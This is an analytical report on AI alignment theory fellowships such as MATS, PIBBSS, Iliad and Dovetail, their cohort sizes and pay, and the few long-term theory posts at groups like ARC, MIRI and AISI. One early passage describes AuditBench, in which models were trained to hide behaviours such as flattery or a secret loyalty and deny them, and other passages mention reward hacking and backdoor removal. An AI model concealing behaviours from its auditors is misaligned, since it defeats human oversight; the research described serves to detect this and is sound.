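# Theory fellowships in AI alignment and the shortage of long-term posts for their alumni

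## What theoretical alignment researchers do and how they enter the field

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) defines AI alignment as "making AI systems consistent with human norms and preferences". Most alignment researchers work empirically, training and testing existing models and measuring what happens. Theoretical researchers pursue the same goal mainly through proof, formal modelling and conceptual argument. People usually enter theoretical research through a fellowship, a paid research placement of about 6 to 12 weeks under a mentor. Few organisations employ theorists for years at a time, which has raised the worry that fellowships train more aspiring theorists than anyone can pay to continue.

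### An experimental question and a theoretical one

Experimenters can measure how well an auditing method detects whether a trained model is hiding something by building models that are. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with downloadable weights, to show one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it not to admit to the behaviour. They made 56 models by varying the training methods. A second AI system questioned each model with a choice of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The system succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many different openings for the target model to complete. A tool that pushed the target's internal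 activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

Someone outside the field can see from those numbers which tools worked. Newcomers could also do the work. The first six authors were fellows, either in a programme run by the AI company Anthropic or at MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a fellowship based in Berkeley and London.

MATS also has a theory track, where the mentor Abram Demski asks, "When should one boundedly rational learning-theoretic process come to trust another?" A boundedly rational reasoner, whether a person or a machine, has limited time and memory. Demski explains on the stream's page, MATS's *Abram Demski*, that observation won't settle the question because patterns in an intelligent agent's behaviour are hard to generalise from. The agent can break them, often on purpose. Demski therefore starts with an agent deciding whether to trust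 itself, which seems like the easy case but which Demski still finds difficult.

A theorem from 1955 gives some idea of the difficulty. Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. Write □P for "P is provable". The assurance is then □P → P, for every statement P. But Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give in this form, gets in the way:

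□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the agent can prove the assurance for some statement P, it can already prove P. So an agent that could prove the assurance for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent of this kind cannot fully trust a reasoner as strong as itself, let alone a stronger one. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. Much of the work on trust is a search for other conditions under which the handover could still go well. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the aim as finding out when agents that can modify themselves will preserve the properties that make them safe.

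### What counts as theory

The trust problem belongs to agent foundations, the branch of theoretical alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, reasoning and trust. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world is too big for her to model in full, she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she can alter herself. The standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei, but a real AI system is in Emmy's position. It is unclear what choosing the best action means for Emmy, because her choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. Another of her problems is how to build a smarter successor that she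 can trust to stay faithful to her goals.

Other theorists start from neural networks, the systems that engineers build. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory that would closely predict experimental results from first principles. One MATS stream takes a similar approach, using simplified models to study how training goes wrong, for instance when a network learns to collect reward without doing the task as intended. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that also takes MATS fellows, wants to explain mathematically why a network behaves as it does. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, ARC is currently trying to make predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates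 from running the network on many samples.

Conceptual researchers rely more on argument than on theorems. They try to work out what a word like "agency" or "alignment" should mean, or which assumptions a case for a system's safety depends on. The MATS theory track also includes some philosophy that is not about making AI systems safe, such as a stream on whether AI systems can be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally). A fellow in the theory track is therefore not always a theoretical alignment researcher.

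Theory is hardest to separate from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likens interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, but this distinction is hard to apply to actual research groups. Arb Research classifies ARC as theory, but Simplex and Timaeus as interpretability. Simplex studies the geometry of networks' internal representations, while Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to study how structure forms during training. MATS, however, places the stream of Simplex's Paul Riechers and Adam Shai in its theory track, alongside ARC's. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security has a still broader category for theoretical foundations, which includes formal verification, control theory and the problems of embedded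 agents.

The field is so small that including or excluding one group can noticeably change a count of theorists. The definition above, which is based on a researcher's main methods, clearly includes ARC. It is unclear whether it includes Simplex and Timaeus, because their members both prove things and run experiments, so anyone giving a total needs to say whether it includes them.

### From a first course to paid work

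A newcomer usually begins with a course or a part-time project. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a guide for people starting research, warns that the field is "highly fragmented across different researchers", so learners have to piece it together from scattered work. The next step is a fellowship such as MATS. MATS applicants choose among tracks, broad research areas such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Governance. Within a track they apply to streams, each built around the research agenda of one mentor or group of mentors.

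According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the programme that starts in January 2027 receive $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, or $19,200 in all, plus housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. Each fellow meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who keeps the project moving. Fellows work alongside one another, attend seminars, write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

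A fellow also gains a mentor who can vouch for them, which they soon need when applying for an extension, a further period of funding after the main programme. At MATS, an extension lasts 6 or 12 months and requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement. MATS says it accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply, while one of its recruitment posts says over 80% of all fellows receive extensions. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone applies, and neither is for theory fellows alone. The same post gives the extension stipend as $7,680 a month.

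After the extension, fellows move on to a job or a grant, and their experience differs by stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, fellows in the empirical stream run by Anthropic researchers usually finish with a paper as first or joint first author. They often go on to long-term posts at Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research. The page includes no similar statement about theory fellows.

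Alex Altair's career shows one route a theorist can take. Altair was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and then a MATS scholar, and Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, now lists Altair as its leader. Along the way, Altair won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for a collaborator. *Work with me on agent foundations* advertised the position at $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, with "a decent chance of extension". Whoever took it could well have gone on to another short placement.

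### Why theory fits this sequence poorly

The first difficulty is time. The MATS programme that ended on December 4, 2026 lasted ten weeks, and in Demski's stream, fellow and mentor aim to settle on a topic by the second week. In an earlier project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, Altair found that people needed about six weeks to get up to speed on one problem. He wrote that results on such questions seem to take longer than three months. Someone working full time may get up to speed sooner, though perhaps not twice as fast. Altair thinks the benefit of extra hours on a big abstract problem starts to drop at around 20 hours a week.

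Established researchers also make slow progress. In *Understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a year of work in 2025. A paper drafted in 2024 had treated self-modification as a special class of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. The next paper, in 2025, allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, which Demski calls an incremental improvement. Two of the four people Demski mentored at AI Safety Camp that spring became co-authors of the 2024 draft, not the new paper.

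Some theoretical tasks fit into ten weeks. Altair's list of sample projects includes explaining a known theorem to new readers and extending a published result from one time step to several. The MATS extension also gives many fellows most of a year. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a mathematical study of how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, came out of one such extension. The total length of funding is therefore less of a problem for theory than the timing of decisions about fellows. Mentors have to endorse a fellow for the extension, and employers read a fellow's first write-up, when the main result may still be months away. MATS itself expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

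The other difficulty is judging the work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* counts formal methods and experimental feedback among the things that make alignment research easier to evaluate. A specialist can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it is much harder to tell whether those assumptions describe anything that matters for real AI systems. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria", since part of the task is to find definitions that researchers will come to accept. The group describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers share no settled set of concepts and methods. This is also why Demski looks for philosophical as well as mathematical skill in fellows. A strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to tell which theorems are worth proving.

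A dispute in the comments on one of Altair's essays shows how hard it is for an outside employer to judge this research. Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that experiments are not relevant to it, because the powerful agents it concerns do not exist yet and current models do not show the phenomenon in question. One commenter replied at length that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory that explains nothing about either gives no reason to believe it about anything else. Another cited Turing machines and information theory as ideas that came from this kind of thinking. I think most readers would grant that both had a case, but neither could settle the dispute with measurements like the success rates in *AuditBench*.

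AI tools may ease the first difficulty more than the second. AI helped substantially with the mathematics in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is quickly taking over technical execution, and that the bottleneck is now turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the formal version captures it. Africa did not expect this bottleneck to change within 18 months. If Africa is right, fellows can prove more in ten weeks than before, but readers still have to judge whether the results were worth proving.

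More people may leave these programmes hoping to do theory than there are long-term positions for them, meaning paid research work likely to last at least two years. The remedy for such a surplus would depend on its cause. If theory has little to contribute, the programmes should train fewer theorists or prepare them for other work. If good theorists go unhired because employers cannot recognise good theory in time, shrinking the programmes would lose more of them, and funding longer posts would do more good. The surplus may also be small, or most of the people in it may never have meant to stay in theory. Finding out requires knowing how many people the programmes take in each year and how many of them do theory.

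## The fellowships that train theorists

MATS is the largest of the fellowships that take theorists, with 120 places in summer 2026, but most of its fellows do empirical work. The PIBBSS Fellowship, the Iliad Fellowship and a fellowship at Dovetail are smaller and focus more on theory. All four programmes publish their dates and how much they pay, but their cohort sizes are harder to find. Dovetail's is the only one where it is clear that every fellow does theory.

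### The MATS theory track in autumn 2026

MATS paid its autumn fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks. The theory track had eight streams, and five clearly fit the definition of theoretical alignment research. Those five include Demski's stream on trust, ARC's on explaining neural networks, and one on building simplified models of how training goes wrong.

Another stream studies groups of agents. Its mentor thinks existing accounts of agency poorly describe agents that model one another, merge or make threats, and wants an account of intelligence that covers such agents. The last of the five streams studies when an AI system can prove that its output is correct. It uses probabilistic proof systems from complexity theory, in which a checker with little computing power asks random questions and catches a false claim with high probability. Papers from this stream often pair a theorem with an experiment.

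The remaining three streams are harder to classify. Simplex's stream builds on its mentors' finding that networks trained to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) represent beliefs about the process behind the text in the geometry of their activations. Fellows there can do mathematics, engineering or both. Another stream tries to make AI models better at questions that have no clear right answer and can be addressed only through argument. One example is acausal trade, the idea that agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about each other. The work is conceptual, but it aims to produce a better model. The third stream, on AI welfare, falls outside alignment research.

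Mentoring varies widely. ARC's fellows work in its offices, most of them on several projects and sometimes with more than one mentor. Demski's fellows get a one-hour individual meeting each week and a two-hour group meeting that may include outside collaborators. The mentor for research on groups of agents comes in about two days a week for open-ended discussion and prefers to give little guidance in between.

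Across the track, MATS looks for fluency in proofs, probability or something comparable, preferably demonstrated in written work. Strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Individual mentors set their own requirements. The stream on groups of agents lists no required qualifications, while Simplex wants people who work fast and have real experience in research or software. Every fellow should finish with something concrete, such as a paper, technical report, conceptual write-up or formal result.

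Theory mentors also do most of the selecting. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked all applicants to write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then took one or two standard assessments of coding and research taste. Theory applicants skipped these and chose streams, where mentors could interview them or set their own tests. A matching process then combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants'. So MATS has no common test of whether someone can do theory, and a theory fellow's place depends heavily on one mentor's judgement.

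### Three cohorts a year

MATS used to run two cohorts a year. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, wrote while raising money for 2026 that each had 100 fellows. Kidd wanted to expand the winter and summer cohorts to 120 and add one in the autumn. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page calls it the largest so far. The first autumn cohort followed in September. MATS has scheduled the next cohort for January 19 to April 10, 2027, and another will run from June to August.

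MATS has not published the size of the autumn cohort. If all three cohorts had 120 places, it would take 360 fellows a year. It has also opened a separate residency, which it says will take at most 30 people a year across three intakes.

MATS has become much harder to get into since it first opened applications in summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 429 applicants, an acceptance rate of 15% and a cohort of 63. By summer 2025 the rate was 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026 it was 5.7%. These percentages don't all have the same denominator, so the rise from 4.3% to 5.7% may not reflect a real change.

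Acceptance rates have still fallen over the long term, because applications have grown faster than places. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Since the winter of 2023–24, applications have grown about fivefold while places have only doubled. None of these acceptance rates is for theory alone.

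### How many theory applicants got in

The best evidence on theory comes from the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows applicants from the first form to an offer and separates them by the tracks they ticked. The website lists no author or publisher, so the attribution to MATS is an inference. It is based on the phrase "how we're selecting" and on the use of application records, mentors' ratings of fellows and an alumni survey, which few people outside MATS could have. MATS (2026) dates all 31 analyses to May 10, 2026, and says their purpose is to design the autumn selection process.

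The counts are consistent with MATS's other announcements, since 126 offers is about right for 120 places. The accompanying commentary is less reliable. It describes theory applicants as passing most stages at higher rates than empirical applicants, but the counts show this at only one of the four stages.

| Stage, summer 2026 | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical | All applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
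| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached mentors' review | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |

The columns overlap because applicants could tick as many tracks as they liked. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had ticked Empirical and 36 had ticked Theory, so at least 17 had ticked both. Some of them presumably joined empirical streams. The cohort had at most 36 theory fellows, assuming that theory streams chose only from people who had ticked Theory.

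The mentors' lists suggest a lower number. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* gives the length of each stream's list, except for streams that ranked fewer than five people. Demski and Richard Ngo, who works on multi-agent theories of intelligence, each ranked 13 applicants. ARC ranked six, and Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus together ranked five. That makes 37 names, some of which may appear twice.

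Of the applicants on a list, 48% of those who had ticked Theory got an offer, compared with 67% overall. At those rates, the four streams would have made between 18 and 25 offers, and smaller theory streams would add a few. The number of theory fellows that summer was probably in the twenties, though this is a rough estimate that counts Timaeus as theory.

More surprisingly, 39 of the 63 people on the waiting list (62%) had ticked Theory, compared with 31% of all applicants. Theory mentors may have found more people they wanted to take than they had places for. But a long list also takes a mentor little effort to write, and some of the 39 were probably waiting for an empirical stream. Still, the figures are little evidence that MATS struggled to fill its theory places.

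It is less clear whether MATS filled its places with the best people. In summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, using a language model to score them. The score for empirical applicants gave mathematics a weight of only 7%. ARC's ranking had a correlation of −0.52 with this score, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Ngo's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the separate mathematics score. Lists of six and 13 names are too short to prove much, but the results are consistent with MATS's later decision to send theory applicants straight to the mentors.

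Applications are a poor guide to how well fellows will do. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These figures cover only people who were admitted, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Even so, many rejected applicants would probably have done as well as some of those admitted.

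### PIBBSS and Iliad

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) Fellowship brings in researchers from other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and philosophy. Each fellow works with a mentor on a project that connects their field to AI safety. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

In 2026 the fellowship went from one cohort a year to two. The summer cohort spent three months in London, where PrincInt paid fellows $4,000 a month plus housing support. The first winter cohort runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS offered its roughly 20 fellows $3,000 a month, plus accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. An older version of the Principles of Intelligence home page also lists about 20 fellows in the summer cohort. This is consistent with the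 total of at least 73 alumni since 2022, or about 18 a year.

Applicants, mostly doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, send a CV and a statement of 600 to 800 words, but don't need a project. Shortlisted applicants have up to three rounds of interviews, during which they develop a proposal and find a mentor. This suits people who know a lot about dynamical systems, say, and little about alignment. It also makes the fellowship hard to classify, because a project that starts from ecology or linguistics might end in a theorem, an experiment or an essay.

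Some of the fellows do theory. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to give alignment a mathematical foundation, was a mentor in summer 2026 and asked for people who had already proved original theorems. A typical project was to write up an existing idea from the agenda more rigorously, perhaps with some basic results, which is a realistic amount of work for three months. Exceptional fellows might then get a further paid fellowship at CORAL, Kosoy's research group, if it had the money.

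Principles of Intelligence has also offered established researchers an affiliateship that pays $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months. The affiliateship still existed in spring 2026, when PrincInt advertised for a programme director to supervise "fellows and affiliates". The number of affiliates is not public.

Its third programme has changed more. In autumn 2025 it recruited for a residency with Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* describes a six-week residency, in London or online, that paid $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. The next year, according to its *Announcing*, Iliad split this pilot into a taught course of about a month, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month Iliad Fellowship. PrincInt helped to run the summer 2026 fellowship and for a while advertised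 it as the June residency, so including both in a count would count the same fellows twice.

Iliad then expanded quickly. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad added a fellowship in London from September 7 to December 4, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Later, Iliad (2026) opened three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December, each lasting 11 to 14 weeks in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It said it added them because it had many good applicants and because the time left before powerful AI seemed short. Altogether, Iliad scheduled five fellowship cohorts to start between June and December 2026, but it has not published the size of any of them.

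Mathematical ability is the main criterion. Applicants need a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or equivalent research experience. Those without this background can take the Intensive first, and doing well there can lead to the fellowship. The Intensive is easier to enter. In April it accepted 16 of 40 applicants, and the organisers thought later rounds might have up to 30 places. It ran or was due to run six times in 2026. Its students are learning the field and do no mentored research, so they should not be counted as fellows.

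Iliad also expects a different product than MATS does. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) describes the goal as "a fleshed-out research proposal". According to a listing by the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, fellows get help using the proposal to raise 6 to 24 months of funding from philanthropic donors. This is sensible because theorems take longer than three months, and fellows don't have to pretend that the main result is ready. But they then depend on a donor to pay for the rest of the work.

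### Dovetail

Dovetail's fellowship is the only one of the four devoted entirely to agent foundations. It grew out of Altair's earlier one-person placement. For 2026 Dovetail had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and offered £30 an hour for ten weeks. A fellow working full time would earn £12,000, and fellows with other commitments could work half time.

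Altair and Alfred Harwood planned to lead a group of roughly four to six people, working mostly online. The group would meet two to five times a week, because the problems take a lot of conversation to explain. Fellows look for useful formal definitions of ideas such as a world model (an agent's picture of its surroundings, which it uses to plan), and then try to prove theorems about them.

Dovetail's selection process tests that skill more directly than a coding assessment could. After a short chat and an hour-long interview, applicants spend 6 to 10 hours reading and thinking about a problem and write a detailed proposal. Dovetail pays them £200 for this. Postdocs can apply, as can undergraduates who are ready for graduate-level mathematics. Dovetail asks for a write-up at the end.

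Because of the grant, fellows had to live in the UK, start by June 1 and finish by mid-August. Dovetail could offer mathematicians a summer in agent foundations, but any extension depended on further money.

### Places each year

The published figures add up to at most about 82 places: 36 at MATS in summer 2026, 40 at PIBBSS and 6 at Dovetail. Many of the MATS and PIBBSS fellows are not theorists, but the sum also leaves out two MATS cohorts, every Iliad cohort and the affiliates. Iliad is the most important omission, because nearly all its fellows are mathematically trained and it runs more cohorts than any other programme. Even with only ten fellows per cohort, it would add 50 places a year. A total of a hundred or more theory places across all the programmes is plausible, but the programmes have not published enough to confirm it. Some fellows go through more than one programme, so there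 are fewer people than places.

| Programme | Cohorts starting in 2026 | Places per cohort | Theory places a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS theory track | Summer and autumn; winter track unknown | At most 36 in summer, probably in the twenties; others unknown | Unknown |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | 2 | About 20 | Unknown share of about 40 |
| Principles of Intelligence affiliateship | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
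| Iliad Fellowship (successor to the PIBBSS × Iliad residency) | 5 scheduled | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dovetail fellowship | 1 | About 4 to 6 | About 4 to 6 |

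## Which long-term positions exist for theorists

In late 2026, the organisations that mainly do theoretical alignment research employ about a dozen theorists in posts that seem likely to last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has perhaps five to ten more. Groups on the border between theory and neighbouring fields could bring the total to about 40, though some of them hire on hourly contracts. These numbers are rough because they come from staff lists and outside estimates, some of them a year old, and depend on what counts as a long-term position.

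### Where to draw the line

A position counts as long-term here if it lasts at least two years, through either a single contract or dependable renewal. The cut-off is arbitrary, but a much shorter one would make little sense for theory, where even a year's work may bring only a modest advance. Two years gives a theorist time to try another idea if the first one fails.

A one-year grant that the funder might renew counts as a long-term position only if renewal is dependable, for instance because the funder has set the money aside or nearly always renews such grants. Someone who wins three uncertain one-year grants in a row has not held a long-term position, because they could never plan more than a year ahead. The same goes for a founder who draws a salary from a single grant, since the job lasts only as long as the grant does, whatever the founder's title.

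A MATS extension is too short to count as a long-term position. Even a fellow who does the 12-week programme and then gets the longest extension has funding for only about 15 months in total.

A university postdoc, a temporary research job for someone with a doctorate, counts as a long-term position if the contract runs for at least two years and the holder can spend the time on alignment theory. Whether they can often depends on the professor who is paying. It is better to count funded PhD places separately. They fit the wording of the definition because they last several years and come with a stipend, but PhD students are still training and will need a job afterwards.

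The best public headcount is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which can overstate the number of posts open to theory fellows. A researcher at an AI company who does theory one day a week may well have a permanent job, but adds only 0.2 FTE. Five such researchers add up to one FTE without creating a post that a theory fellow could apply for.

### Twelve out of 604

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that 67 active technical AI safety organisations had 604 FTEs in September 2025. McAleese labelled three of them "agent foundations": Dovetail with 5 FTEs, Kosoy's group CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. ARC, labelled separately as theoretical research, had 4. Together, these four groups had 12 FTEs, or 2% of the technical total.

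A broader definition of theory would add Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2), which McAleese classed as interpretability. It could also include ACS (5), an interdisciplinary group, and Softmax (3), which works on aligning systems of many agents. That would bring the total to 30, or 5%.

McAleese's post gives a total of 629 FTEs in the text, including 25 at three organisations that had closed, but 645 in the bottom line of the table. The table's rows add up to 629, or 604 without the closed organisations, so 645 looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the figures for theory.

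McAleese found the organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The researcher thought this left out the many academics and others who work on safety without calling it that. Many Chinese groups were also missing. McAleese estimated that CHAI had 10 full-time-equivalent staff, while the researcher would have said 18.

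McAleese agreed that the number was only a proxy for the size of the field and considered adding a category for people who split their time between safety and other research. The critic replied that some of the missing people work almost entirely on safety.

The critic has a good point about theory. Arb Research lists 2025 work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser on removing hidden backdoors from a model without first detecting them. It also lists a paper by John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson on one of ARC's conjectures. Goldwasser and Aaronson are professors of computer science, so a search for AI safety organisations would not find them. Their own jobs are not open to people finishing a fellowship, but the count may be missing the postdocs and PhD places that such professors can offer.

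McAleese's method can also make theory look better supplied than it is. Dovetail was recruiting for ten-week places the same month, so several of its five FTEs were probably temporary. The method also gives each organisation only one label, so a theorist at a large institution is counted under the institution's category.

Arb Research instead counted staff by research agenda. Its section on theory gives staffing estimates for eight agendas, most of them "1-10" FTEs, which add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. Even that range is unreliable, because some people appear more than once. John Wentworth, for example, is listed both for work on how AI systems form concepts and for work on predicting the behaviour of powerful agents. The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the work.

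The names are more informative than the ranges. Arb Research names about 40 different people across its theory agendas, though it doesn't claim the list is complete. That is more than three times McAleese's 12, partly because it includes people at AISI and people with no obvious employer. A list of people doing theory doesn't show how many can count on being paid for it in two years.

### Permanent posts at ARC

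ARC comes closest to being an ordinary employer of theorists. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, one more than McAleese had counted a year earlier. The membership may have changed more than the number of researchers. Only two of the five people Arb Research named on ARC's agenda in 2025, Jacob Hilton and Victor Lecomte, were on the 2026 list. The other three may have left, gone part-time or only ever been visitors.

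One of the five is Paul Christiano, who came back in summer 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) expected the organisation to "grow rapidly over the next few months" and promised another hiring round for researchers. By November ARC was hiring, but mainly for visiting positions that typically last ten weeks. Most of its team joined that way. ARC will consider direct applications for permanent jobs, but it sets a much higher bar for them. A theory fellow hoping to work there should therefore expect at least one more short placement first.

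Whether a fellow finds an opening also depends on when the fellowship ends. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of that year, so someone who finished a fellowship that spring would have had no position to apply for there.

Even a permanent post at ARC depends on a risky piece of research. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own labour obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC might or might not then turn to another theoretical problem. It intends its permanent posts to last and is trying to expand, so they still meet the definition of a long-term position, but the same could once have been said of MIRI's theory posts.

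### How MIRI gave up most of its theory

By McAleese's figures, MIRI had ten FTEs in agent foundations before 2024, more than Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal had together in 2025. Agent foundations lost MIRI, its largest employer, between 2022 and 2025, while the whole technical field roughly doubled from about 300 FTEs to 600.

MIRI first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards communications and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). In early 2024 it still named research as one of its three objectives, but expected policy and communications to take priority (MIRI, 2024). That June it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about getting significant results from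 this kind of work in time.

MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but they decided against both of these gentler options.

Lack of money does not explain the decision, because MIRI still had funds that might have supported theorists and chose to spend them on something else. It ended 2024 with about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million that it spent each year from 2019 to 2024. Its central projection for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a heading that now covers most of its governance work.

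The change was abrupt for the theorists. Demski, who had been on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) of having been out of a job for a little over a month without securing new funding. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and applications for grants and jobs took up more of it later. As a stopgap, Demski invited readers to fund the research through small, regular donations on Patreon. One reader replied that a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer. Demski continued the same research and was mentoring MATS fellows two years later, but the job at MIRI no longer existed for another theorist to fill.

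At the end of 2025, MIRI was still supporting "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its *Team* page in May 2026 included Sam Eisenstat, who has developed a mathematical theory of concepts, and Max Harms, who writes about corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Benya Fallenstein was also listed under "Research", with no field given. This suggests that MIRI has two or three theorists left. McAleese's total excludes them because, in the table, MIRI's technical work counts as having closed in 2024.

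### Smaller groups and neighbouring fields

CORAL and Orthogonal are so small that one departure could halve or close them. McAleese counts two FTEs at CORAL, while Arb Research counts three working on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Orthogonal had one FTE in September 2025. Dovetail is bigger, mainly because of its short-term fellows.

Timaeus is larger and has been hiring, though not always for jobs that meet the definition. In January 2026 its *Research scientist and research engineer roles* offered contract work at $50 to $100 an hour, rates based on a salary of $80,000 to $160,000 plus a premium of about 30%. The pay is good, but an hourly contract doesn't guarantee work the following year. That spring Timaeus advertised again, for three research scientists, an engineer and possibly a research lead. Filling the first four posts would have added 50% to the eight people McAleese counted.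 The researchers would apply singular learning theory to alignment, so a strong mathematician could fit in well, although much of the work would involve experiments on trained networks.

PrincInt recruited for both short and long posts in spring 2026. It wanted some people on contract to help finish a conference submission and others who were "looking to permanently work for us". Contractors who did excellent work could also be considered for the full-time jobs, much as ARC's visitors can go on to join its staff. PrincInt said the contract roles were in its ambitious mechanistic interpretability division, which tries to work out in detail how trained networks compute their answers. These jobs might suit a theory fellow willing to change fields, but they are not clearly theory jobs.

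The table below lists these employers and AISI. The last column is an estimate of how many people at each one do theory in a post that is likely to last.

| Employer | FTEs in September 2025 (McAleese) | Other evidence | Likely long-term theory posts |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| ARC | 4 | Five full-time researchers, September 2026 | 5 |
| MIRI | 0 (10 before 2024) | Two or three probable theorists on staff, May 2026 | 2–3 |
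| CORAL | 2 | Three FTEs on its agenda, 2025 | 2–3 |
| Orthogonal | 1 | None | 0–1 |
| Dovetail | 5 | Two leaders and short-term fellows, 2026 | 0–2 |
| AISI | 50, nearly all in other work | Five to ten FTEs on proofs about safety methods, 2025 | 5–10 |
| Timaeus, Simplex, ACS and Softmax | 18 | Timaeus hiring in 2026, partly on contract | 0–18 |

The first five rows total 9 to 14 posts. The last row has a wide range because the count depends on how theory is defined and on the terms of each contract.

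### Theorists in larger institutions

AISI may employ as many theorists as ARC, or twice as many. Arb Research estimates that five to ten FTEs, mostly at AISI, work on what it calls asymptotic guarantees. McAleese's count doesn't list these theorists separately, because it puts all 50 of AISI's technical FTEs under evaluations, the testing of what AI models can do. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety method would work if it had enough of what it needs, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot a false claim more easily. These proofs describe what would happen in the limit, and the researchers then have to ask how close a real system comes.

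This work counts as theory under the definition used here. Some of the people involved also do other work, so five to ten FTEs could be spread over more staff. It is also unclear how many of the posts are permanent.

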